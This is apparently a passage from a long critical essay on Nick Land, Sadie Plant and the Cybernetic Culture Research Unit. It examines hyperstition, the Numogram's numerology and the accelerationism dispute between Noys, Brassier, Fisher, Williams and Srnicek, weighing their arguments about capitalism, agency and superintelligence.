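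Land argues that even if people own the machines that do most of the work, they don't control them, because owners can't do what they like with them. He says in "Meltdown" that the investing class benefits only by conforming to the rule of profit maximization, and in "Machinic Desire" that ownership has become as nominal as democratic sovereignty. A worker whose pension fund holds shares in a thousand companies doesn't direct any of them, and an owner who refuses to automate faces the same competition as everyone else.

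This is right about individual owners, but a legislature can bind all of them at once, as many have done with child labour laws. Land replies that fascist and social democratic governments were both allergic reactions to a capitalism that had escaped its owners, and that they fell into "irreversible crisis" in the 1980s. Governments in rich countries still spend about two fifths of national income, so they seem to have survived the crisis.

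### Why the runaway might not burn out

Land knew that runaway processes usually burn out. In "Circuitries" he quotes a follower of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote that unchecked positive feedback destroys the system it occurs in. Land answers that this is true only of short-range runaways, which produce more of the same thing until they collapse, whereas a long-range runaway redesigns the system itself. Bacteria in a dish, for example, multiply until they have eaten all the food, but bacteria in general have been evolving for more than three billion years, and as some exhausted one kind of food, others appeared that could live on something else.

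This improves on the simple picture of feedback and explains why Land thinks crises don't count against him. But it doesn't show that capitalism is a long-range runaway process, since evolution also redesigns species, and most species that ever lived are extinct.

Plant and Land apply the same idea to current events. They define catastrophe as "the past coming apart" and anastrophe as "the future coming together". They list global warming, AIDS, software viruses, nuclear proliferation, refugees and the decline of the nation state, and suggest that this apparent crisis is really a convergence. According to the critic Simon Reynolds, their title reverses Wiener, who valued stability, because Plant and Land welcomed the tendency of markets to create disorder and weaken control. It's hard to see what global warming and AIDS could be converging on, though, and the same list would fit a simple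 collapse.

Land's best example comes from the origin of life. DNA needs complicated chemistry to copy itself, but natural selection could have built that chemistry only if something was already copying itself. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that clay crystals were the first things to copy themselves. Some crystals might have come to assemble organic molecules because this helped the crystals spread. Eventually the molecules could copy themselves and no longer needed the clay. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought a similar takeover was under way, and Land follows him in "Machinic Desire", with humans in the place of the clay.

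The clay example shows how a process could build its own replacement without anyone intending it, as Land's argument requires. But Cairns-Smith's theory is still speculative, and people, unlike clay, can foresee being replaced, and some will object.

### "An invasion from the future"

The argument so far runs forwards in time, but "Machinic Desire" reverses its direction. Land writes there that the history of capitalism is only "what appears to humanity", and that behind it the future is invading the present in the form of "an artificial intelligent space". The New Yorker profile shortens this phrase to "an artificial intelligence", but "space" suggests something spread out, like a network or a market, more than a single machine.

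Triple Ampersand (2025) connects the image with Freud, who described trauma as an invasion. Freud thought an organism has a shield against shocks from outside but none against its own drives. In Land's version, capital gets in through what people already want, so it doesn't have to conquer them.

Taken literally, the invasion is backward causation, in which a machine in 2050, say, brings about events in 1500. Land gives this reading some support when he says AI won't arrive from a laboratory because people are moving towards it, "where it is already lurking, in the future". For the literal reading to be true, the future would have to be as real as the present, which many philosophers believe. Later events would also have to influence earlier ones, and nobody has found anything in the history of trade that requires such an explanation.

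The bilking argument raises a further difficulty. Suppose the machine of 2050 caused Italian merchants to invent double-entry bookkeeping. People who know about the bookkeeping could decide never to build the machine. If they succeeded, the effect would have happened without its cause. To avoid this, a literal reader has to assume that someone will build the machine anyway. So the invasion can't be evidence that superintelligence is coming, because believing in the invasion already requires that assumption.

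On a deflationary reading, Land is describing a process by its end, as historians often do. Nobody in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years' War had begun, because that description depends on the war ending in 1648. It doesn't follow that the war's end caused anything that came before it. Similarly, if superintelligence does emerge from the world economy, and the earlier steps were among its causes, a later historian could truthfully write that it began to assemble itself in the Renaissance. Land couldn't have known in 1993 that superintelligence would arrive, so on this reading his claim about an invasion is a forecast written in the past tense.

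Land's remarks about money suggest something in between. He says that economic quantities introduce the future "as an abstract magnitude", and he points to the growth of credit. A company that borrows to build a chip factory is acting on sales it hopes to make in five years, and if the bank doubts the estimate, nobody builds the factory. Here the future affects the present only through people's beliefs about it, which can be wrong. In the late 1990s investors paid for a lot of optical fibre that went unused for years because the traffic they expected didn't come.

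Land would probably have rejected all of these readings. He says that his circuits frustrate "both mechanical and teleological interpretation", and he calls the future machine virtual, which in Deleuze's vocabulary means real but not actual. One way to understand this is to picture a marble rolling around a bowl. The lowest point helps to explain the marble's path before the marble gets there, but the shape of the bowl is a fact about the present. If capitalism has a shape like that, someone should be able to describe it without mentioning the future, and the word "invasion" then adds nothing to the explanation.

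### Kant, Bataille and human self-importance

Land's phrase "what appears to humanity" draws on Immanuel Kant. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant argued that space and time are forms of human experience, and that people can't know what things are like apart from the way they experience them. If before and after belong only to human experience, perhaps the future doesn't really come after the past. But Kant's argument also implies that people can't know whether reality in itself contains an intelligence that is putting itself together. Land accepts Kant's view of time but ignores this limit on knowledge when he describes what lies outside time.

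Land justifies this in "Machinic Desire" by criticizing Kant, who he says examined what the mind's operations can legitimately do but never asked what produced them. Kant still treated the human subject as the source of its own laws, an idea Land regards as a leftover from the religious doctrine of the soul. Land takes from *Anti-Oedipus* the idea that an impersonal process produces the subject along with everything else. Thought is then "something that matter can do", and there is no obvious reason why only human matter should do it. In Land's view, capitalism finishes Kant's work by building other things that think, which shows people that their way of thinking is only one of several.

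In his *Aeon* essay, Lê says that Land's motive throughout his career was to attack human narcissism, the belief that reality revolves around us, by confronting people with death, which none of their values will survive. On Lê's account, Land thought around 1988 that a revolution against capitalism was the best way to do this. By 1993 he thought that capitalism itself would do it better, because a coming superintelligence would show how limited human intelligence is.

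Lê's *Unknown Lands* starts with Land's early readings of Schopenhauer, Nietzsche, Freud and Georges Bataille, which Land used against Kant and his successors. According to *Land Down Under* (Hurst, 2026), Lê wrote most of the book in 2017 and 2018, so he formed his view of Land well before the chatbot boom. *Introduzione al pensiero di Nick Land* (Guariento, 2017) also begins with Kant, Freud and Bataille, and assigns Deleuze, Guattari and cyberpunk fiction to a separate phase. The two accounts are compatible, since Land could have kept the same aim while replacing most of the sources he used to pursue it.

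Land's first book, published in 1992, was about Bataille, a French writer on eroticism and sacrifice. Bataille believed that the sun gives living things more energy than they can use, and that they have to get rid of the surplus in luxury, festivals or war. He thought that saving the energy or putting it to use only postpones this. In his account, people sometimes lose their sense of being separate selves, in ecstasy or when they are close to death, but only briefly, before they go back to work. Land completes this idea with his account of capitalism, in which people lose that sense of self and don't get it back.

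Bataille's ideas don't fit capitalism perfectly, because capital grows when owners reinvest what they could have wasted, which is the bourgeois thrift he despised. Land seems to acknowledge this problem in "Meltdown", where he writes that each part of the system encourages lavish spending while the system as a whole has to restrain it.

Lê's reading makes Land more consistent, but I don't think it should make anyone more afraid of losing their values.

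A machine more intelligent than any human would show that human intelligence isn't the best there is, but not that kindness or music is worthless. Copernicus didn't show that either when he argued that the earth isn't at the centre of the universe. Land's story is also rather flattering to people, since it makes the commerce of Renaissance Europe the point at which the future enters history.

Reza Negarestani, who helped to compile Land's collected writings, has since turned against him. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), he attacks positions that allow no reasons to count against them. Land's position is close to being one. If human reasoning is only a tool that capital uses until a better one comes along, so is Land's own reasoning, and he needs to explain why readers should trust it.

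### Plant, weaving and women's work

Plant reached similar conclusions by a different route. *The Most Radical Philosopher* (Lê, 2022) traces her thinking back to her doctoral thesis and first book, both about the situationists, radicals of the 1950s and 1960s who thought that capitalism could absorb any protest by selling it, as it does with Che Guevara T-shirts. Plant wanted a form of criticism that nobody could absorb. Although companies sell machines too, she found it there, because machines were becoming more autonomous and so, she thought, were escaping human purposes altogether.

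She called her position cyberfeminism, a term that she and the Australian art group VNS Matrix both coined in 1991. She started from the premise that men had treated both women and machines as tools with no purposes of their own, and argued that women became more independent as machines did.

In *Zeros + Ones*, published in 1997 as she was leaving academia, Plant gives this a history. Joseph Marie Jacquard's loom of 1804 used a chain of punched cards to control which threads it lifted. Charles Babbage adopted the cards for his Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer that he designed but never finished. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the engine would weave algebraic patterns just as the loom weaves flowers and leaves. Plant concludes that software descends partly from weaving, which she regards as women's work. She also includes typists, telephone operators and the women employed as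 "computers" to do calculations by hand. Her history is selective, since many of the master weavers who used Jacquard's looms in Lyon were men. But it corrects Land's version, in which machine intelligence seems to come from trade and finance, with almost no role for the people who operated the machines.

Plant also contributed the idea of an intelligence that no one commands. A telephone exchange or a computer network can do things that none of the people connected to it planned, and she thought social change worked the same way. She said women's independence was growing "almost as an automatic process", rather than because feminist politics was driving it.

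Many feminists disliked Plant's position. Caroline Bassett asked whether it was a politics at all or just a prediction, and Susan Hawthorne and Renate Klein thought it worked only for the privileged. Lê defends Plant but calls her position a "feminism without women", because it frees traits traditionally called feminine, such as a fluid identity, rather than women. These criticisms are hard to answer, because an automatic exchange can take over a telephone operator's work without making her any freer.

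### Whether a market can be intelligent

Plant's uncommanded network is relevant to an objection to Land, that a market can't be an intelligence because there is no agent there. An intelligent being normally has aims and a picture of the world that helps it pursue them. In a market, the buyer wants a low price and the seller wants a high one, and the price they agree on isn't an aim of the market. Their aims don't add up to a single aim either. In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that even if every shopper has consistent preferences, their combined demand need not look like the demand of any one consistent shopper. The price of tin also doesn't contain a model of the mine, so a trader who wants to know what would happen if another mine closed has to work it out herself.

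Land's best reply is that many things solve problems without a central self or a picture of the world. In "Circuitries" he says that cybernetics develops "functionally, and not representationally", and he follows Deleuze and Guattari in describing the unconscious as a swarm without unity. An ant colony can find a short route to food although no ant knows it. The ants leave a scent as they walk, and those on the shorter path return sooner, so the scent builds up faster there and attracts more ants. Single neurons don't know anything either. As for the missing aim, Land later wrote that the runaway process's "only purpose is itself."

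This shows that a market could be intelligent without a commander, but it doesn't settle whether the market has a purpose. We can say that ants' trails are for finding food because colonies that couldn't find food died out. The world economy hasn't competed with a population of other world economies, so nothing has selected it for growth in the same way. Land might point to his claim in "Meltdown" that innovative "hot" cultures always destroy and recycle "cold" ones, and market societies did overrun many others. But such competition favours wealth and military power, and for most of history a society could have plenty of both without getting noticeably closer to superintelligence.

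Land also shifts between two meanings of "intelligence". He begins with the ability of markets to allocate goods such as tin, and ends with something that surpasses humans. An ant colony is intelligent in the first sense, but nobody expects it to become superintelligent. If markets do produce superintelligence, it will be by funding the engineers who build it. Land's judgment of the engineering was better than one might expect. In "Meltdown" he dismissed expert systems, which follow rules written by specialists, and favored connectionist systems, which learn from examples and now include large language models. In "Circuitries" he guessed that artificial intelligences might need "a few decades" to surpass biological ones. That was a reasonable forecast in 1992, and it doesn't depend on capitalism already being an intelligence.

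## The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit and self-fulfilling fictions, 1995–2003

Land described capitalism as an invasion from the future but never explained how the future could affect the present. The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (Ccru) suggested that it does so through stories. A story about the future can change what people do now, and their actions sometimes make the story come true. The group worked on this idea from 1995 until about 2003. If the idea is right, it poses a problem for the claim that superintelligence is inevitable.

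### A name on a door

Sadie Plant was about to give up academia when Warwick offered her a research fellowship in 1995, with the prospect of a centre of her own. She accepted and brought many of her students from Birmingham. *Renegade Academia* (2009), which Simon Reynolds wrote ten years earlier after visiting the group, describes a frantic first year of reading groups and seminars. The members included Mark Fisher, who later wrote *Capitalist Realism*; Steve Goodman, who makes electronic music as Kode9; Anna Greenspan; Suzanne Livingston; and Maya B. Kronic, who later edited Land's collected writings. In 1996 they organised a conference with DJ sets between the talks. According to The Paris End, Land lay on the ground and croaked into a microphone while jungle, a fast British dance music, blared. Someone apparently walked out shouting that some people were still Marxists.

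Warwick had expected something closer to internet studies. Plant told Reynolds that it was hard to find external examiners for work that crossed so many disciplines, and a member of the philosophy department challenged Livingston's doctoral research by asking what neurology had to do with capitalism. Plant resigned in March 1997, before the university had finished the paperwork for the centre, and Land ran the unit for one more year. Andrew Benjamin, the philosophy department's director of graduate studies, told Reynolds that the unit had never officially existed, although an office about fifty metres from his own had its name on the door. The group was delighted with this and mentioned it in an email about its history.

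Members and staff disagreed about why the unit left. Members said that Land effectively had to resign to attend their conference in October 1997, because the department had scheduled him to explain the group's research at a seminar on the same day. Reynolds gives the further reason that Land's recent work didn't count as philosophy when the department assessed its publications. Benjamin denied any conspiracy. Urbanomic, the press that publishes the group's work, blames the unit's termination on its "frenzied interdisciplinary activity". Benjamin's account seems more likely for the unit itself, since Plant's departure had left it without official standing. The department also didn't stop Fisher from submitting a doctoral thesis on "cybernetic theory-fiction", *Flatline Constructs* (Fisher, 1999), after the others had gone. But the members may well have been right that nobody in the department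 wanted Land to stay.

When Reynolds met the group, seven members were working above a branch of the Body Shop in Leamington Spa, a few miles from the campus. They showed him a spiral diagram that they said came from a Professor Barker. When Reynolds took Barker to be imaginary, Land said they would be reluctant to use that word now, because they had learned far more from Barker than from supposedly real teachers.

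Kronic writes in the memoir "Nick Land: An Experiment in Inhumanism" that Land wanted a signal from outside human self-regard, and that the search demanded "a total disregard of normative method". FoAM's *nick land* reproduces the passage. Kronic, who left the group before the worst of it, later told the *Guardian* that it had become "quasi-cultish" by about 1998. The philosopher Iain Hamilton Grant, another associate, said that several members had breakdowns. Land had one too. A former research student of Land's recalls in Prospect's *Nick Land the alt writer* that Land disappeared around the turn of the century and ended up in Shanghai. The group's collected writings run to 2003, but it has no clear end date. Fisher remarked that nobody had ever formally constituted or disbanded it.

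### Hyperstition and the self-fulfilling prophecy

The group used the word "hyperstition" for a fiction that helps to make itself true. Ccru's *Lemurian Time War* loosely defines hyperstitions as "fictions that make themselves real", and an earlier definition, from 1995, also describes such a fiction as functioning as a time-travelling device. In a 2009 interview with the writer Delphi Carstens, Land more soberly called hyperstition a positive feedback circuit that includes culture as a component. He said that a superstition is merely a false belief, whereas a hyperstition helps to cause what it describes. One of his examples was cyberspace, a word that the novelist William Gibson introduced in a 1982 story. Land thought the idea had attracted the investment that made it real.

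Gibson's fiction can't have started the internet, because American researchers had connected the first computers to its predecessor in 1969. His fiction may have made people more eager to invest in the internet in the 1990s, but cheap modems did too, and it would be hard to separate the two effects.

*Lemurian Time War by Ccru*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hyperstition as a concept that brings itself into existence when someone conceives of it. Conceiving of something is not enough, since people have imagined dragons without making them real. People also have to act on the fiction in ways that make it more believable or attractive to others.

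The sociologist Robert Merton described much of this in 1948 as the "self-fulfilling prophecy". In his hypothetical example, a rumour spreads in 1932 that a sound bank is about to fail. The depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash. Each withdrawal makes the next one more reasonable, so a bank run is also a positive feedback circuit that includes a belief.

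Hyperstition covers some cases that Merton's definition leaves out, because his prophecy starts as a false belief, whereas a hyperstition need not be a belief at all. The Ccru recommends a "positive unbelief", in which someone tries out a picture of the world for its practical effects without deciding whether it is true. An engineer can copy a gadget from a film she knows is fiction, and an investor can buy shares in a company he thinks is worthless if he expects other people to want them. Researchers have since looked for a more literal case, in which texts about AI influence the language models that learn from them. Apart from the time travel, hyperstition doesn't involve any mechanism that would have surprised Merton.

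Merton also saw that a self-fulfilling prophecy can be stopped. Bank runs became rare in the United States after the government began to insure deposits, because people who will get their money back anyway have little reason to rush to withdraw it when they hear a rumour.

The group did produce one modest hyperstition. Its fiction includes a Miskatonic Virtual University, named after a college in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. In 2024 a publisher called Miskatonic Virtual University Press reprinted the group's journal as *Abstract Culture* (CCRU, 2024), so the imaginary university now has a real press. But a small press is easy to start, and fame alone does not make a fiction real, since Lovecraft's monsters have been famous for much longer and still do not exist.

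### "Lemurian Time War"

The Ccru presents this story as the testimony of an informant, William Kaye, whom it claims to have met in March 1999. Kaye works in the private library of Peter Vysparov, who studies the links between fiction and magic. In December 1958 William Burroughs visits the library and finds an old picture book called *The Ghost Lemurs of Madagascar*. He falls into a trance and remembers writing it as an old man, but the copy is in the handwriting of Captain Mission, a pirate who founded an anarchist colony on Madagascar around 1700 and took the book as his guide. The real Burroughs published a story with that title in the magazine *Omni* in 1987.

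Burroughs is horrified, because the book seems to prove that someone has already written the next 29 years of his life. In the story, he takes up the cut-up technique in the hope of breaking this script. The Ccru admits in passing that it found no evidence that he was in New York that winter.

The Board, an organisation that polices time, wants to contain the damage. It likes closed loops and hates spirals, because a spiral has a loose end and can spread. The Board considers Burroughs a suitable author for the 1987 story because it expects nobody to take him seriously, and once he publishes it, the loop appears complete. Then he changes the ending in a later book, *Ghost of Chance*, and the lemurs return. The group continued the tale in Urbanomic's *The Book of Paths*, in which Kaye has died and the Ccru spends part of 2003 following up hints in his papers.

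The Board serves a system of control that the Ccru, following Burroughs, calls the One God Universe. This system rules through a fiction but denies that it is fiction, so its version of events looks like the only possible one. In its universe, everything is already recorded, including the future. The Ccru argues that realist novels help the system by repeating its picture of the world, and that critics help it when they treat Burroughs as an experimental stylist. Korzybski had praised writing for carrying information across time. In the story, Burroughs sees a "horrible new meaning" in this, because books can also bind people to a future they had no part in choosing.

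The word virus comes from a line in Burroughs's *Ah Pook Is Here* suggesting that a virus may be only a series of pictures "that makes itself real", which is almost the definition of hyperstition. The time loop adds an idea that wasn't in *Electronic Revolution*, a book that is copied without ever being composed. Burroughs writes the lemur book after remembering it in Vysparov's library, and the library has it because Mission copied it out in a vision he shared with Burroughs. That would make the book a perfect word virus, but its sentences would have no origin, which is a good reason to think that no such book could exist.

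Burroughs described a more modest kind of time travel. In RealityStudio's *Mayan Caper*, one of his texts, the narrator folds today's newspaper into yesterday's and says that he is literally moving back to the time when he read yesterday's. Folding the papers together could remind him of that time, but it couldn't take him back to it. Burroughs also called cut-ups "virus time bombs", according to RealityStudio's *Battle Instructions by William S. Burroughs*.

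Even the pirate is probably fictional. He comes from a popular 1728 book about pirates, and most historians think its author made him up. The Ccru writes that he "appears in historical record", which is true only because later writers believed the book.

Physicists have described paths through space and time that loop back on themselves, so that a later event helps shape an earlier one. In a footnote, the Ccru argues that if nature allows only consistent loops, nobody should need a law to enforce them. Yet the Board has agents and a policy, so it must be afraid that the future could turn out differently. In this story, then, the idea that the future is settled is the Board's propaganda, a point that later admirers have sometimes missed. The theorist Amy Ireland (2017) also interprets Land's thought through the figure of the spiral, but she treats the future as fate, which only looks new to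 people inside the process.

### Letters, numbers and the keyboard

Land thought that numbers might provide the signal from outside, since they don't depend on human meanings the way words do. In *One Two Many*, Lê (2019) describes Land's "numbering practices" as attempts to open language to a technology that is outgrowing human comprehension. Lê first discusses Land's use of machine code and binary symbols, and then his use of set theory, logic and the numerology of the Kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition.

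The letter code is the easiest part to try. In the table that OCCU, an anonymous zine, prints, the digits keep their usual values, A is 10, B is 11 and so on up to Z, which is 35. The value of a word is the sum of its letters, and words with the same value are supposed to be connected. "Machine" comes to

22 + 10 + 12 + 17 + 18 + 23 + 14 = 116.

"Bucket" and "chicken" also total 116. Matches like these are bound to turn up, because if 20,000 English words all have totals below 400, an average of at least fifty words share each total. The group also used digital reduction, which means adding a number's digits until only one is left. This turns 116 into 8 and leaves nine possible results, so each word matches thousands of others, and anyone looking for a connection between a machine and one of those words will find one.

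The group's best-known diagram, the Numogram, uses only the ten digits. It pairs digits that add up to nine, and each pair leads to the pair containing the difference between its two digits. For example, 8 and 1 differ by 7, so they lead to 7 and 2. Those differ by 5, so they lead to 5 and 4, which differ by 1 and lead back to 8 and 1. The two remaining pairs, 6 with 3 and 9 with 0, lead only to themselves. The Ccru thought this arrangement contained a map of time. Spike Art Magazine's *Nick Land November* reports that in 2025 the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson held up the Numogram on his show while a guest blamed the group for a coming AI apocalypse.

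The pattern is real, but it depends on counting in tens. In base eight, where the highest digit is 7 and the pairs add up to 7, three pairs form a loop and only one is left over. People probably count in tens because they have ten fingers, so the Numogram is an unlikely place to find something inhuman.

Land seems to have seen this problem. He describes another system, the Tic Xenotation, which he attributes to Barker and which has no base and no numerals. Land builds it on the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of prime numbers in exactly one way. A colon stands for 2, brackets around a number *n* mean the *n*th prime, and numbers written side by side are multiplied. So `(:)` is the second prime, 3, while `::` is 4 and `(::)` is the fourth prime, 7. The system is elegant, and the mathematician David Matula had published much the same idea in 1968 as a way of numbering tree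 diagrams. But it only rewrites numbers, so words that already share a number still look the same. "Machine" and "chicken" both become `::(:((:)))`.

Land had graduate students take acronyms from the chapter titles of *A Thousand Plateaus* and draw diagrams from the positions of the letters on a QWERTY keyboard. Kronic told The Paris End that it was "a good experiment". The keyboard looked promising because its layout really is an order that machines and habit have imposed on the alphabet. Typewriter makers settled it in the nineteenth century, and economists often use it as an example of lock-in. But we can't learn anything about the book from it. "The Geology of Morals" would give TGOM, which runs down from T to G, across to O and down again to M. On a French keyboard the M is one row higher, and Deleuze and Guattari's own title, which was in French, would have given different letters.

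Land also drew on more serious mathematics. Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain all the real numbers, and Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths about numbers unproved. According to Lê, Land used these results to show how far reality exceeds human logic. But Gödel's theorem applies to computer programs at least as clearly as it does to people, so it isn't evidence of a superior order that machines can reach. Gödel turned formulas into numbers, as the group did with words, but each formula could be recovered from its number, whereas a word can't be recovered from a number such as 116 in the group's system.

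A proper test of the letter code would fix the rules before anyone looked at the results. A researcher could ask other people for 200 pairs of related words, count how many pairs have equal totals, and then repeat the count a thousand times with the 26 letter values shuffled at random. If the real code produced more matches than almost all the shuffled ones, and did so again with new words, the result would need an explanation. Neither Land nor the Ccru seems to have published such a test, and without one the published examples don't amount to a finding. By disregarding method, they gave up the means of telling a real pattern from chance. Language does have an underlying numerical order, and language models use it, but they learn it from how people use words, not from the order of the alphabet.

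### Two stable futures

Hyperstition survives all this because it doesn't depend on the numerology. For example, a new kind of machine might have a 0.9 chance of success if most investors believe in it, because they pay for the work, and a 0.1 chance if most of them doubt it. An investor puts in 100 and gets back 200 if the machine succeeds. If most investors believe, the expected return is 0.9 × 200 = 180, so it makes sense to invest, but if most doubt, it is only 0.1 × 200 = 20, so it makes sense to stay out. Either belief is therefore justified when most investors hold it, because their decisions to invest or stay out change the machine's chance of success.

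Both futures are stable. In the doubting world, the one project in ten that succeeds may persuade a few people, but the nine that fail will make most of them doubt again. To move from one future to the other, something has to change the minds of more than half of the investors, and the feedback then reinforces their new belief.

With the same physics and engineers, the machine would have had one chance in ten of working if most investors had started out as doubters. People in the believing world will probably miss this, because they see nine projects in ten succeed and conclude that the machine was always going to work.

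Hyperstition, taken seriously, counts against the claim that superintelligence is inevitable. If stories about superintelligence help to bring it about, it becomes less likely when people tell other stories or ignore these. If it will arrive whatever anyone believes, the stories make no difference and aren't hyperstitions. An accelerationist could reply that the belief is inevitable too, but would need a separate argument for that. The columnist in Spike Art Magazine, who thinks that much of Land's scenario has already arrived, still refuses to accept that the outcome is settled.

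The best accelerationist argument here is that competition favours beliefs that lead people to build. Suppose ten countries decide separately, and each has a 0.9 chance of success if its investors believe and a 0.1 chance if they doubt. If only one country believes, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 96 per cent. Even if all ten doubt, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The successful country then gets richer and the others copy it, but they don't copy countries that built nothing.

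I think this is a strong reply, and it is close to Vinge's argument about rival governments.

But it assumes the ten attempts are independent. If all ten countries need chips from the same few factories, widespread doubt will also lower the one believer's chances. Competition also doesn't always reward the people who build. Britain and France believed in supersonic airliners and built Concorde, but only their own national airlines bought it. It stopped flying in 2003, and airline passengers have crossed the Atlantic more slowly since. Whether people benefit from believing in superintelligence depends partly on laws, taxes and what rivals can agree on, just as government deposit insurance removed the benefit of believing rumours about banks.

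## The name "accelerationism" and the dispute over steering, 2008–2017

After 2008, Land's readers began to argue about whether laws, taxes and agreements between rivals could steer the process. They called this school of thought accelerationism, a name they took from one of its critics, the British theorist Benjamin Noys.

### How a critic named it

Noys used the name "accelerationism" in a blog post on 20 October 2008, *Accelerationism* (2008), although most accounts, including *A Marxist heresy?* (Cunningham, 2015), date it to 2010. He called it "a term I've coined", but allowed that someone might have proposed it without his knowledge. Roger Zelazny had already used "Accelerationists" in his science-fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967) for characters who want to share technology that a ruling class keeps to itself in order to pose as gods.

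Noys was replying to Alex Williams, who wrote the blog Splintering Bone Ashes. Critics at the time admired music that sounded haunted by futures that had never arrived. Williams instead proposed speeding up the turnover of fashions until the whole system collapsed. Noys recognised an older idea in this. The playwright Bertolt Brecht had welcomed behaviourist psychology, which he saw as a tool for influencing buyers, because "the path leads only over the dead body of capitalism".

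The post also quotes a definition from a book that Noys had yet to publish, *The Persistence of the Negative*, where it appeared with small changes (Noys, 2010). In his account, accelerationists think that if capitalism produces the forces that dissolve it, they should make capitalism more extreme, so "the worse the better". Noys coined the word in 2008, but the University of Chichester's *Accelerated Times?*, his employer's account of his research, dates the coinage to 2010. It adds that blog debates had already informed the definition.

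Noys applied the definition to *Anti-Oedipus*, *Libidinal Economy* and a 1976 book by Jean Baudrillard, not to Land. Baudrillard hoped that the system would reverse and destroy itself.

Noys's main objection is that these writers leave nobody who could act. Marx expected workers to overthrow capitalism, and there were unions and parties that might have done it. Deleuze and Guattari put their hopes in the schizophrenic, and Noys asks where the schizophrenics are. If nothing lies outside capitalism and nobody inside it can overturn it, capitalism has to overturn itself, and people act only on its behalf. Noys thinks the events of the following decade exposed this weakness. The French writers had attacked the rigid, regulated economies of the post-war years, but then governments deregulated them, and a theory of "the worse the better" had little to offer the people who suffered, such as a steelworker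 who needed a union or unemployment benefit when his plant closed in 1981.

In *Apocalypse, tendency, crisis*, a 2010 essay in Eurozine, Noys adds that accelerationists accept the claims made for capitalism at face value. He follows the historian Gopal Balakrishnan, who argued that a culture of constant novelty had concealed a slowdown in the real economy since the 1970s. The American figures support this. Output per hour grew by about 2.8 per cent a year between 1947 and 1973, enough to double it in 25 years, and at about half that rate over the next two decades. But Balakrishnan also counted the internet among the period's unimpressive achievements, and it later supplied text for training large language models.

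The objection about agency doesn't show that accelerationism is false. If nobody can intervene, Noys has described a predicament rather than a mistake in the theory. He prefers to look for points of leverage inside the system. In 2008 he quoted Walter Benjamin's suggestion that revolutions might be the human race reaching for a train's emergency brake, but that helps only if there is some way to stop the process.

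### Brassier and Fisher on Land

In September 2010 Fisher invited Noys to an event on accelerationism at Goldsmiths in London (Noys 2014, *Malign Velocities*). Ray Brassier, a philosopher who had edited Land's collected writings with Kronic, also spoke there. According to passages a blogger quotes in *Nowhere Fast*, Brassier said that Land had once considered militant lesbian feminist guerrillas the only revolutionary subjects, but later could no longer endorse radicals of any kind, so he could only affirm impersonal processes and hope they would bring about the next phase. Brassier also warned that people who have tactics but no strategy end up working for someone who has a strategy.

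Brassier also had a more philosophical criticism, which Williams summarises in his e-flux essay. Land treats thinking as an event in the world that differs only in degree from other events. On that view, it is hard to say what makes a thought correct. If a faulty calculator gives 54 for 7 × 8, the 54 is as real an event as 56 would have been, and only a rule of arithmetic makes it wrong. Steering also requires a standard, because nobody can correct a course without some way of judging it wrong. Brassier follows Kant in thinking that people are free when they act on rules they can justify, and he calls this kind of freedom a cultural achievement, whereas Land is interested in capital's freedom from human interference.

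Fisher saw the difference between Land and Williams as one of agency. For Land, he wrote, capital is the only agent that matters, whereas Williams thought capital "must be assisted to become something else". But Fisher asked what group would be willing and able to assist it, and worried that without one the discussion was a "theoretical parlour game". This troubled him as much as it did Noys, although they were on opposite sides of the dispute.

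In 2013 Fisher rejected the idea that accelerationists want to intensify whatever capitalism does. He argued that not everything people make under capitalism belongs to it, and that the desires to accelerate are those that capitalism feeds on but can't contain. The evidence that capitalism can't contain some desires is mixed. In 1999 people used Napster to swap songs without paying, and the record industry seemed unable to contain that desire, but within about a decade companies were selling subscriptions to much the same thing. Wikipedia, however, is still free and written by volunteers.

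### The 2013 manifesto

On 14 May 2013 the website Critical Legal Thinking published *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics*, in which Williams and Nick Srnicek adopted Noys's word for their own programme. They begin with climate breakdown and complain that existing politics can't deal with it. In a thesis that *Movement of the Day* reproduces, they reject what they call folk politics, meaning a preference for local projects, direct action and groups without leaders. A community garden can improve a street but has no effect on a bank that trades in forty countries. They want a left that is comfortable with technology and large, abstract systems.

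Williams and Srnicek accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration. In physics, a car that rounds a bend at a steady 50 kilometres an hour is accelerating, because its direction changes. They think capitalism moves quickly but can't change direction, since whatever a firm invents has to make a profit. For them, steering therefore means choosing what new technology is for.

Automation is their main example. Suppose ten workers each earn £400 for a 40-hour week and make 40 units, so wages come to £10 a unit. A new machine then doubles each worker's hourly output. The firm could keep all ten at the same weekly pay for 20 hours' work and still make 400 units, at £10 each in wages. Or it could sack five workers and keep the other five on full hours, making the same 400 units at £5 each in wages. Competition favours the sackings, so the workers get their free time only if a law or a union binds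 every firm in the industry.

In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Srnicek and Williams called for full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income for everyone and a weaker work ethic. By then they largely avoided the word "accelerationism" because it had come to mean too many things.

The manifesto also defends economic planning. One of its examples is Project Cybersyn, which the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer designed for Salvador Allende's government in Chile. Factories reported their output by telex, and a computer in Santiago checked the reports for signs of trouble. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find out which roads were open and where goods were short. This was a success, but it lasted a few weeks, and coordinating deliveries in an emergency is much easier than deciding what an economy should produce for the next ten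 years.

Williams reports an argument by Negarestani against Land's idea that computation could carry capitalism to superintelligence. Computers round numbers off, and in some systems a tiny error grows until it ruins the forecast. An error of 0.001 that doubles at every step is larger than 1 after ten steps. The argument isn't strong against Land, because an intelligence doesn't need to predict the world exactly in order to act in it. But it also applies to planners, who do need forecasts. Williams accepts this and suggests modelling a range of outcomes rather than a single one, as weather forecasters do.

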